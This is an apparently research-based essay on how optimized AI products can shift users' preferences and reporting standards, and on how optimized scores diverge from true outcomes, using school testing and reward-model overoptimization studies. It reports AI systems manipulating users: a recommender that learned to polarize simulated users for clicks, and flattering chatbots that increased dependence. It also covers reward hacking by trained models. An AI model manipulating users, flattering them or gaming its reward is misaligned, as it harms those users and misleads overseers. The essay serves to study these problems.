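A feed trained on Bob's daily reactions would learn to show him conspiracy theories, because the first day loses 100 points and every later day gains 100. Over three days, this strategy totals 100 points, against 30 for leaving him alone. A survey at the end would favor the same choice. Bob the believer would give the ten days 1,000 points, whereas a Bob whom the feed had left alone would give them 100, and an independent polling firm would record the same answers as the feed's owner. Adding scores from different states of mind also assumes that a point means the same in each. Carroll and colleagues note that scholars dispute this assumption. It fails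 when a respondent's reporting standard changes.

Scoring everything by Bob's original views would protect him, but if he had started out as a believer, it would trap him in that belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. For instance, a therapy chatbot trained on a new user's preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible training objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing.

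A second example uses the same scores as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of Diana's trainer but not of Bob's feed, yet a formula that uses only the scores must rate the two the same. A table of wellbeing reports has the same limitation.

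A system can find such strategies without anyone designing them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when a recommender can earn more reward later by changing a user's opinions now. They tested for it with Q-learning, a standard method in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. The program recommended 30 political articles in a row to one of five simulated users. It chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time and earned a reward for clicks. The most left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. The simulation made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles after being shown the opposing side's, a rule based loosely on social media research.

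The trained program spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it recommended the articles that the user now liked more. It left the centrist user's opinions alone because it could not change them, but it used the same three phases on partisan users who were not in its training. A much simpler program earned similar rewards without deliberately polarizing anyone, yet repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy.

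The clicks in this simulation were recorded accurately, and users clicked more because their preferences had changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans contrast this with reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the calculation of its own reward, and argue that most proposed remedies for tampering do not carry over to changes in users' preferences. An insulated survey also protects only against corruption of the measurement, so it would accurately record the answers of a respondent whom the product had already changed. The simulation is not evidence that real feeds polarize people, because the polarizing effect was built into it, and it concerns clicks rather than wellbeing.

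### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before recommender systems existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit what it can get. It is no longer frustrated, but it still has no grapes. Elster distinguished this kind of change, which happens without the fox noticing, from deliberately reshaping one's wants, as when someone who cannot afford to travel sets out to enjoy her own town.

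The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to surveys. In one of his examples, researchers asked people in Singur, near Calcutta, about their health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were generally more deprived, and Sen attributed their answers to low expectations, which made the survey misleading even though it was fully insulated.

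Martha Nussbaum described a change in the other direction in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not protested until a government program encouraged them to see their conditions as bad, and then their discontent rose sharply. Satisfaction surveys taken before and after would have made the program look like a failure.

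Sen and Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people are doing, and that evaluators should look at capabilities, or what people are able to do and be. A chatbot user who has grown content with fewer friends resembles the widows in some ways. But a company may select a product because it produces good survey answers, while nobody had selected the widows' circumstances for that reason.

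### Evidence from sycophantic chatbots

Flattering advice can change people's judgments within one conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It also reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. The 2025 preprint describes two of them in detail.

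In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which online readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply that either endorsed the narrator's behavior or agreed with the online readers, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. The endorsement made them rate themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with a version that did not flatter, the sycophantic version raised their belief that they were right by 1.04 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49 points. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality.

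Study participants considered flattering and non-flattering chatbots equally objective, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users know chatbots flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centered and dogmatic. A survey therefore cannot rely on people to report whether a chatbot has changed their judgment.

An outside interviewer who asked these participants whether they had treated a friend fairly would have heard the changed view. The experiments don't show how long the change would have lasted, because they measured it right after the conversation. They also measured intentions rather than actual apologies. Nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, so some participants who became more confident may have been right.

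In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day.

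People who used the sycophantic version felt better after their sessions and found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 SD). They did not spend detectably less time with others or feel detectably less understood by them. The sycophantic version would have scored higher than the neutral one in ratings inside the app but lower in an outside survey of social satisfaction.

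The outside survey would not have shown what made up the 0.20 SD shift. Ibrahim and colleagues call the shift "perceptual rather than behavioral" and suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises people's expectations of human relationships. If so, much of the shift came from a change in the standard participants applied, since they rated their friends lower although the friends behaved as before. But if a person enjoys an evening with friends less because a chatbot has accustomed her to constant agreement, that loss is part of the effect on her wellbeing, and the time she spends with friends does not measure it.

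Other results support the idea of a raised bar. In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem once with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic group expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 SD). In the three-week trial, people felt more understood by others than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points when it was neutral but only 0.13 points when it was sycophantic. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. That estimate is weaker evidence than the drop itself, because the researchers did not randomize how understood people felt, and social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that flattery turns people against those they have quarreled with. Among 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame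 the other person more.

### When a changed judgment is a better one

Teachers, friends and therapists change people too, and nobody dismisses a graduate's opinion of her education because the education shaped it. The women in Andhra Pradesh came to see their situation more accurately. If a chatbot helps a woman recognize that her partner's threats are not normal, her satisfaction with the relationship should fall.

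This objection shows that a change in the reporting standard is not in itself harmful, but the change still distorts the survey results. The difference in reports understates the benefit of the hypothetical tutor, which made people more demanding, and overstates the companion's. The company would have to know which kind of change had occurred before it could interpret the difference.

A product tuned on user reports also gains influence differently from a friend. A friend who says something unwelcome usually remains a friend, but a company may drop a chatbot version that gets lower ratings for doing the same. Tuning therefore favors changes in users' judgment that make their reports more favorable, whether or not the new judgment is more accurate. It might remove the warning about the partner's threats.

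Several tests could separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and they disagree even about Bob and Diana.

| Test | Bob becomes a believer | Diana comes to like exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved beforehand | Fails | Fails |
| The person approves afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| The person prefers it to having no system, in every state of mind | Fails | Fails |
| The person would accept how the change came about | Probably fails | Passes if the nudges were open |
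| The person is able to do more than before | Probably fails | Passes |

Tests that depend only on the person's scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, because their scores are the same. Carroll and colleagues propose the strictest of these tests, unambiguous desirability, which requires that a person would prefer having the system to not having it in every state of mind the system could bring about. It guards against manipulation, but in both examples it allows the system only to do nothing.

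Elster's contrast between the fox and the deliberate planner points to a test of how the change happened. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman similarly asked whether a person would have resisted a change if she had paid attention to how it was happening. In Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), the deciding factor is the person's own appraisal of the new preference. That appraisal is weak evidence when the product may have shaped it. Believing Bob, for example, may be grateful to his feed. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

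Nussbaum's approach would measure the change by what the person can now do, such as keep friends or make decisions alone. It can detect a loss that the person does not mind. But somebody has to decide which abilities count, and may have to overrule a contented user. A company that wrote its own list could choose abilities its product improves.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering suggests testing the system instead of the person. A recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. This test identifies influence that training has rewarded, but Diana's trainer could fail it as easily as Bob's feed.

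### Partial remedies

A company can try to estimate its product's effect on the reporting standard and subtract it, but each available method relies on an assumption that the product may undermine.

Answers recorded before first use give a starting point that the product could not have influenced, but they cannot alone reveal whether a respondent's standard has changed. Suppose a woman rates her life at 6 in January, before she starts using a chatbot, and at 7 in June. In June, the surveyors also ask her to rate her life in January again, and she now gives it a 5. By her June standard, her life has improved by two points instead of one, and that standard is one point stricter than her January standard. Quality-of-life researchers call the second rating of January a then-test. It depends on how well she remembers January, and a chatbot that regularly tells her how much progress she has made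 could alter that memory.

People can also record beforehand which changes they would welcome, such as whether they would be happy to confide in a chatbot more than in a sister. These judgments may be badly informed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one, so a system held to his original wishes would make him miserable.

An outside body could interview users and non-users about an ordinary week, remove any mention of the product, and ask people who have never used it to rate each account without knowing which group it came from. These judges apply one standard to everybody, so differences in how the two groups score their own lives no longer matter, but differences in what they choose to mention still do. A user who no longer minds eating alone may leave it out, which is a reason to ask factual questions such as how many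 meals she shared. The judges may also undervalue a life they would not choose for themselves. As a product spreads, people who have never used it become harder to find, and they may have picked up attitudes from friends who use it. Software could apply a fixed standard to the accounts, but *Long-term Measurements* warns that scores inferred from people's language only weakly approximate their state of mind.

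**Described cases.** Survey researchers can ask everyone to rate the same invented person, a technique called anchoring vignettes. Suppose the survey describes Maria, who works part-time, sees friends twice a month and sleeps badly. Users of the invented companion rate Maria's life 0.15 SD higher than non-users do. Since the description is identical, the difference estimates the effect on the reporting standard, and the company can subtract it:

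0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 SD

The correction reveals the companion's harm, and it can matter as much in real data. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with surveys in which Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. The adjustment reversed that order.

The method assumes that people judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves. If a chatbot praised only its user's own life, the user would rate herself more generously but not Maria, and the correction would miss the change. The method also assumes that both groups picture the same Maria. If companion users imagine that she has a chatbot to talk to, they are rating a different life from the one the other group is rating. Subtraction also reduces precision. If each difference has a standard error of 0.02 SD and the errors are independent, the corrected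 effect has a standard error of 0.028 SD, so the company needs twice as many respondents for the same precision.

**A period without the product.** If people stop using a product some weeks before the survey, temporary changes in their standards can fade. Suppose the companion's effect on the reporting standard halves every two weeks after use stops, while its harm to wellbeing persists. The survey would show:

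| Weeks without the companion | Effect on wellbeing | Effect on reporting standard | Difference in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 SD | +0.15 SD | +0.10 SD |
| 4 | −0.05 SD | +0.04 SD | −0.01 SD |
| 8 | −0.05 SD | +0.01 SD | −0.04 SD |

The harm may also fade during a break, as users start calling their friends again, so a longer break could hide it. People who have grown attached to the product, as some did over four weeks with relationship-seeking chatbots, may report low wellbeing because of the break itself. No break will undo a change that no longer depends on the product, such as a belief the user has adopted or a friendship that has ended.

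## How far an optimized score and an untouched one drift apart

Even if a product doesn't change its users' standards, its optimized score can rise far above a measure the product cannot reach. Researchers have tracked such pairs in American schools and in the training of language models. These pairs don't measure wellbeing, but they show how large the gap can get and when it appears.

### State tests and the national assessment

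During the 1990s, several US states rewarded or penalized schools for their students' scores on state tests. A school could raise those scores by teaching reading and math better, or by drilling students in the kinds of questions that usually came up. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal testing program, tested a sample of students and at that time published no results for individual students, schools or districts, so a teacher had nothing to gain by preparing a class for it.

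*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared NAEP with the Texas state test, TAAS. Students had to pass TAAS to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own students. The state released the questions after each round, and the next year's questions looked much the same. For NAEP, an outside body chose the schools, trained consultants ran the sessions, and each student answered only a sample of the questions.

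Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose on both tests, but much more on TAAS. The share of the reported gain that the second test did not confirm is

unconfirmed share = (gain on the state test − gain on NAEP) ÷ gain on the state test

Unlike the share of the Goodhart gap that an insulated measure reveals, this figure doesn't depend on knowing how much students really learned.

| Fourth-grade reading, 1994–1998 | Gain on TAAS | Gain on NAEP | Unconfirmed share |
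|---|---|---|---|
| White students | 0.31 SD | 0.13 SD | 58% |
| Students of color | up to 0.49 SD | 0.15 SD | up to 69% |

The second row is approximate because the NAEP figure combines black and Hispanic students, while the TAAS figure, 0.49 SD, is the larger of the two groups' separate gains.

Reading scores also rose in the rest of the country. White fourth graders in Texas gained only 0.08 SD more on NAEP than white fourth graders nationally, and students of color in Texas gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere. In fourth-grade math, Texas NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, so some of what Texas schools did apparently improved students' math. TAAS math scores rose even more over a slightly later period.

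The gap between white and black students' average scores shrank substantially over four years on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about twice as large on NAEP as on TAAS. A company that relied on its optimized score could similarly conclude that its chatbot was helping lonely users catch up with everyone else when they were falling further behind.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS. Students with high TAAS math scores tended to do well on a second math test (correlation 0.46), but the schools' average scores on those two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.02). The schools' averages on the three added tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88.

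With only 20 schools, a correlation of 0.02 is statistically compatible with a true value as high as 0.46, and Klein and colleagues warn that the schools were not representative. But the pattern would fit schools that differed in how much they coached. Coaching that raises a whole class's scores doesn't change how its students rank, but it makes the school's average reflect coaching as well as learning. A company's in-app score could fail in the same way. It might correctly show which users are happier but not which version of a chatbot makes people happier, because the company tunes the versions rather than the users.

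### Objections to the comparison

Texas students might have learned things that TAAS tested and NAEP did not. Klein and colleagues reply that a national panel agreed on the content of NAEP, and they ask how different reading and math could be in Texas from the rest of the country. They also accept the testing researcher Robert Linn's caution that diverging trends do not prove NAEP right. A fixed difference in content would make the scores drift apart only if teaching moved towards the material that TAAS covered and NAEP did not. Critics of high-stakes tests describe this narrowing of the curriculum as one of the problems with such tests.

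Students also have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues answer that low effort should affect every round of NAEP about equally, so it should not distort the gain. That reply fails if students tried less hard with each round. If they instead tried harder on TAAS as the stakes grew, the extra TAAS points would be real but would reflect effort, not learning, and the lack of a matching NAEP gain would be accurate.

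Two other problems suggest that the unconfirmed share is too low. Texas excluded a growing proportion of students with disabilities from testing while the rest of the country excluded fewer, which would exaggerate Texas's NAEP gains. Some students also answered nearly every TAAS question correctly, so their scores had little room to rise.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts these findings with an earlier report, also from the research organization RAND, that praised Texas's gains on NAEP. Klein and colleagues explain that the earlier report addressed a different question, used different data and adjusted for students' backgrounds when comparing states. Researchers can therefore agree that a score is inflated and still disagree about how well the schools are doing.

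### Kentucky, Chicago and other places

Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, shows why rising scores alone are weak evidence of real improvement. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) then investigated how much of the improvement was real. Klein and colleagues cite it among the studies that found score inflation or unwanted test preparation. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers had already attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

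Kentucky's NAEP scores needed checking too, because leaving out students with disabilities can raise an average. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared fourth graders whom NAEP had excluded in 1998 with similar students who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the reading gain since 1994 was as large as first reported. NAEP was well protected against coaching but not against changes in who took it, and the data for this check came from the state test, which was the one under pressure.

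Chicago's school district put 71 elementary schools on academic probation in the 1996–97 school year, and scores on the test it used rose substantially in the second half of the 1990s. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* points out that the student population may also have changed, since new immigrants could have lowered scores and returning middle-class families could have raised them. A second test helps because a population change affects scores on both tests, so it is less likely to explain a difference between their gains.

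In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob extended the comparison with NAEP to several states and found considerable score inflation, including in states with quite different testing systems. The Texas result is therefore unlikely to have come only from a peculiarity of TAAS.

### Gold scores and the distance from the starting model

NAEP tested a given subject and grade only every few years, so the school studies compare a few points in time. Researchers who train language models can check the optimized score against a separate one whenever they like. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the separate score came from the 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges, and the optimized score came from smaller models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

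Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When d is 0, the optimized model gives every reply with the same probability as the starting model. As d grows, replies that were rare become common. For best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of 20 replies gives d = 1.4, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives 3.2.

One question in the study asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The small reward model's favorite among 10 replies was "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Among 100 replies its favorite was a description of a tornado, with a score of 0.90 from the small model and −0.34 from the gold one. Results for single questions jump around, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves:

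best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes against their data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula rises infinitely steeply at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

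Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different faults in the small reward model. Random errors lower α because some of the optimization selects replies that the model overrated by chance. The β term comes mostly from replies unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimization but reached its peak at almost the same d. Penalizing distance from the starting model only made the training settle earlier on the same curve, although the researchers suspect this result depends on their settings.

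### What later studies confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons of replies. GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score, and the formula fitted them with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

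*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when training rewarded answers for meeting a list of written criteria. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts the final gold score at about 28%. Only about 3 of those 15 added points came from a loss of quality, and the rest came from the rising training score. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

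Other studies check the reward against correct answers instead of a second model's opinion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an AI agent that earned points for searching a lot and for citing sources in the right format, whether or not its answers were correct. Its reward was near 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions got 42 of 84 held-out questions right at the first of three early checkpoints and 28 at the third, though its reward rose throughout.

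The decline can start immediately or never happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes research by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true quality could improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. For instance, an error that adds the same amount to every reply's score does no damage because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A company therefore can't assume that its product's true quality will rise further before it falls.

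Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak gain in gold score from optimization grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the main experiment, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, although the logarithm alone explained almost as much (99.0%).

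This growth is very slow. If the pattern continued, matching the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion. The theory also implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels, but Aouad and colleagues leave testing it with human preferences to future work.

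Fresh data can postpone the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining on human feedback. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Collecting new ratings also wouldn't correct a bias shared by the raters, since people who enjoy flattery would overrate flattering answers again.

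### What an untouched reading is worth

The best-of-n formula allows a rough calculation of what a company loses by measuring late. Written out, the gain is αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d at the peak = α ÷ (2β)

The gain there is α² ÷ (4β). If the company goes past the peak by a distance x, substituting α ÷ (2β) + x into the formula gives

gain = α² ÷ (4β) − βx²

so overshooting costs βx², and doubling the overshoot quadruples the loss.

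Suppose a company tunes a companion chatbot, true wellbeing follows this curve with α = 0.10 SD and β = 0.025 SD, and the optimized score rises by 0.12 SD for each unit of d. These numbers are invented.

| d | Gain in the optimized score | Gain in true wellbeing | Goodhart gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 SD | 0.075 SD | 0.045 SD |
| 2 | 0.24 SD | 0.100 SD | 0.140 SD |
| 3 | 0.36 SD | 0.075 SD | 0.285 SD |
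| 4 | 0.48 SD | 0 | 0.480 SD |

Users are best off at d = 2, but the optimized score does not show this. By d = 4, the score has doubled again and users have lost the whole benefit.

Now suppose that tuning adds 0.25 to d each month, and that the company stops only when an accurate insulated measure reveals the decline.

| Delay after the peak | Overshoot | Loss | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
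| 2 months | 0.5 | 0.006 SD | 0.094 SD |
| 4 months | 1.0 | 0.025 SD | 0.075 SD |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 0.056 SD | 0.044 SD |
| 8 months | 2.0 | 0.100 SD | 0 |

Shortening the delay from eight months to four gains 0.075 SD, and shortening it from four to two gains another 0.019 SD, so a company that already measures fairly quickly has less to gain from measuring faster. The loss also ends once the company restores an earlier version, if it kept one and knows which was best.

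Real surveys are noisy, and the curve is nearly flat around the peak, so surveys miss the first part of the decline. If the company can recognize a decline only once it reaches 0.04 SD, tuning will have overshot by √(0.04 ÷ 0.025) = 1.26 by then. If the answers then take four months to arrive, the overshoot grows to 2.26 and the loss to 0.128 SD, which leaves users 0.028 SD worse off than before the tuning began. This loss is almost twice the sum of the losses that noise alone (0.04 SD) and delay alone (0.025 SD) would have caused.

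To predict the peak from early readings instead, a company would need very precise measurements. In the example, wellbeing is up by 0.044 SD at d = 0.5 and by 0.075 SD at d = 1. Two exact readings are enough to calculate α and β and forecast the peak at d = 2. But if each reading has an independent standard error of 0.02 SD, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.09 SD, more than three times its true value, which makes the forecast useless. Gao and colleagues could fit their curves because the gold model can score as many replies as the researchers want.

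With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more slowly than with best-of-n. At twice the peak distance, a model retains 61% of its best gain, whereas best-of-n retains none. Small overshoots still reduce the gain by an amount roughly proportional to their square.

### From the simulation to users

The distance d depends on the amount of training, not on calendar time, and a company may run no training one month and a great deal the next. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew about in proportion to the steps. A company also can't assume that a distance that was safe in another project is safe in its own, since reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had already dropped by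 a third when the reported divergence implied a d of only 0.09.

The gold model is also synthetic. It scores replies and has no wellbeing of its own to measure. Real users can tire of surveys, stop answering, or change their standards after months of flattery, and the gold model reproduces none of this. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what people's ratings reward and what people want. For wellbeing, that error may be the larger of the two. They also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

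None of the chatbot studies described so far contains a comparable series for AI users, with an optimized score and an insulated wellbeing measure at several levels of optimization, although a company may hold one or have published one elsewhere. Han and colleagues at Meta used a similar design, with three levels of weight on hearts, but their second measure was a helpfulness score from another reward model. Kirk and colleagues measured both appeal and emotional health for five versions of a chatbot, and found that the appeal of the friendlier ones faded over four weeks. However, none of those versions had been trained on users' ratings. Anthropic followed users' wellbeing for six months but did not track a score that it was optimizing.

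A developer could produce the missing series by saving its model at several stages of training on user ratings, then randomly assigning people to use the saved versions for a few months. In the invented example, versions one unit of d apart would differ by only 0.025 to 0.075 SD in true wellbeing.

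## Sample size and speed

A developer that wants to tell apart two saved versions of a chatbot whose users differ by 0.025 SD in wellbeing needs answers from about 25,000 users of each. That number follows from the standard formula for comparing two equal groups, with an 80% chance of finding a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm:

respondents per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

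The effect is in SD. The other numbers have these meanings:

- 1.96 is the bar for statistical significance. If two versions are equally good, chance pushes the measured difference more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, up or down, 5% of the time.
- 0.84 provides the 80%. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the center, so a true effect must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for 80% of studies to clear the bar.
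- 2 reflects the two groups. With n respondents in each, each group's average has a variance of 1/n, and the difference between them has a variance of 2/n.

Setting the effect equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula. Halving the effect quadruples the number of respondents.

| True effect | Respondents per group | Invitations per group at a 2.4% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 65,000 |
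| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 260,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 6.5 million |

If the comparison group is far larger than the holdout group, its average adds almost no uncertainty, so the 2 in the formula becomes 1 and the holdout group needs half as many respondents. For an effect of 0.01 SD, it then needs about 78,500. At the response rate of users with ads in Facebook's no-ads experiment, that takes 3.3 million invitations. A company that holds out 1% of its users would therefore need more than 300 million users.

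Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people took part within a week. If Anthropic had split them into two equal groups and asked about wellbeing, it could have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the groups, but probably not one of 0.01.

### What happens when people quit

The best evidence on how large an effect to expect comes from experiments that removed the whole product. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) studied American Facebook users for four weeks around the 2018 midterm election. The researchers recruited people through Facebook ads for a study of "internet browsing" and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts. Among those who would do it for less than $102, the researchers randomly chose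 580 to receive $102 for deactivating and 1,081 to carry on as usual.

Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then led the larger experiments before the 2020 election, in which the control group also gave up the platform for the first week.

| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the ad or got an invitation | 1,892,191 | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
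| Clicked on it | 32,201 | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Consented | 7,455 | 43,249 | 42,658 |
| Entered the main sample | 1,661 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Completed the final survey | 1,637 | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement from deactivating | 0.09 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |

In the 2018 experiment, life satisfaction improved most, by 0.12 SD. Anxiety improved by 0.10 SD, depression by 0.09 SD and happiness by 0.08 SD. Answers to daily text messages asking people how they felt at that moment improved by only 0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none of these gains was statistically significant. For the 2020 experiments, Allcott and colleagues equate the average effect on happiness, depression and anxiety to 3.8% of people saying that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

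Even these samples were barely large enough. The confidence interval for Facebook in 2020 implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.04 SD, and the Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. They also had to pay participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, or $25 for one week. If everyone in the two main samples had complied, the payments would have totaled about $2.1 million.

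Smaller experiments have found larger effects on average. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials of at least a week without social media, including their own from 2018. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a sample of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a sample of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. Small trials are a poor basis for planning because the winner's curse is worst in them. A company that expected an effect of 0.11 SD would recruit about 1,300 people per group, but it would need about 9,300 per group to detect the Instagram effect of 0.041 SD.

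If giving up Facebook for five weeks improves wellbeing by 0.06 SD, a single change to its ranking probably has a much smaller effect. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large (0.012 SD) would take about 109,000 respondents per group.

This inference has a weakness, because quitting removes a product's benefits along with its harms. If contact with friends adds 0.10 SD to users' wellbeing and unfavorable comparison with others subtracts 0.16 SD, quitting would raise wellbeing by 0.06 SD, but removing only the comparisons would raise it by 0.16 SD. In 2020, people who quit also moved about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, to other apps, so the experiments mostly compared one app with others.

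Direct tests of product changes suggest that large effects are rare. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after its biggest ranking change of that period, and a month of using a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health. A developer should therefore plan to detect effects of 0.01 or 0.02 SD unless it has a specific reason to expect larger ones.

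### Getting by with fewer respondents

Asking people the same question before the change can cut the number of respondents by about half. People differ from one another in wellbeing far more than a product change is likely to move them, and an earlier answer predicts much of that difference. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of ρ, the earlier ones account for a share ρ² of the variance in the later ones, which leaves 1 − ρ²:

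respondents per group = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) ÷ effect²

With ρ = 0.7, the multiplier is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so the number of respondents needed to detect an effect of 0.01 SD falls from 157,000 to 80,000. Subtracting each person's earlier answer from the later one is less efficient because it multiplies the variance by 2 × (1 − ρ), which is 0.60 here and exceeds 1 when ρ is below 0.5.

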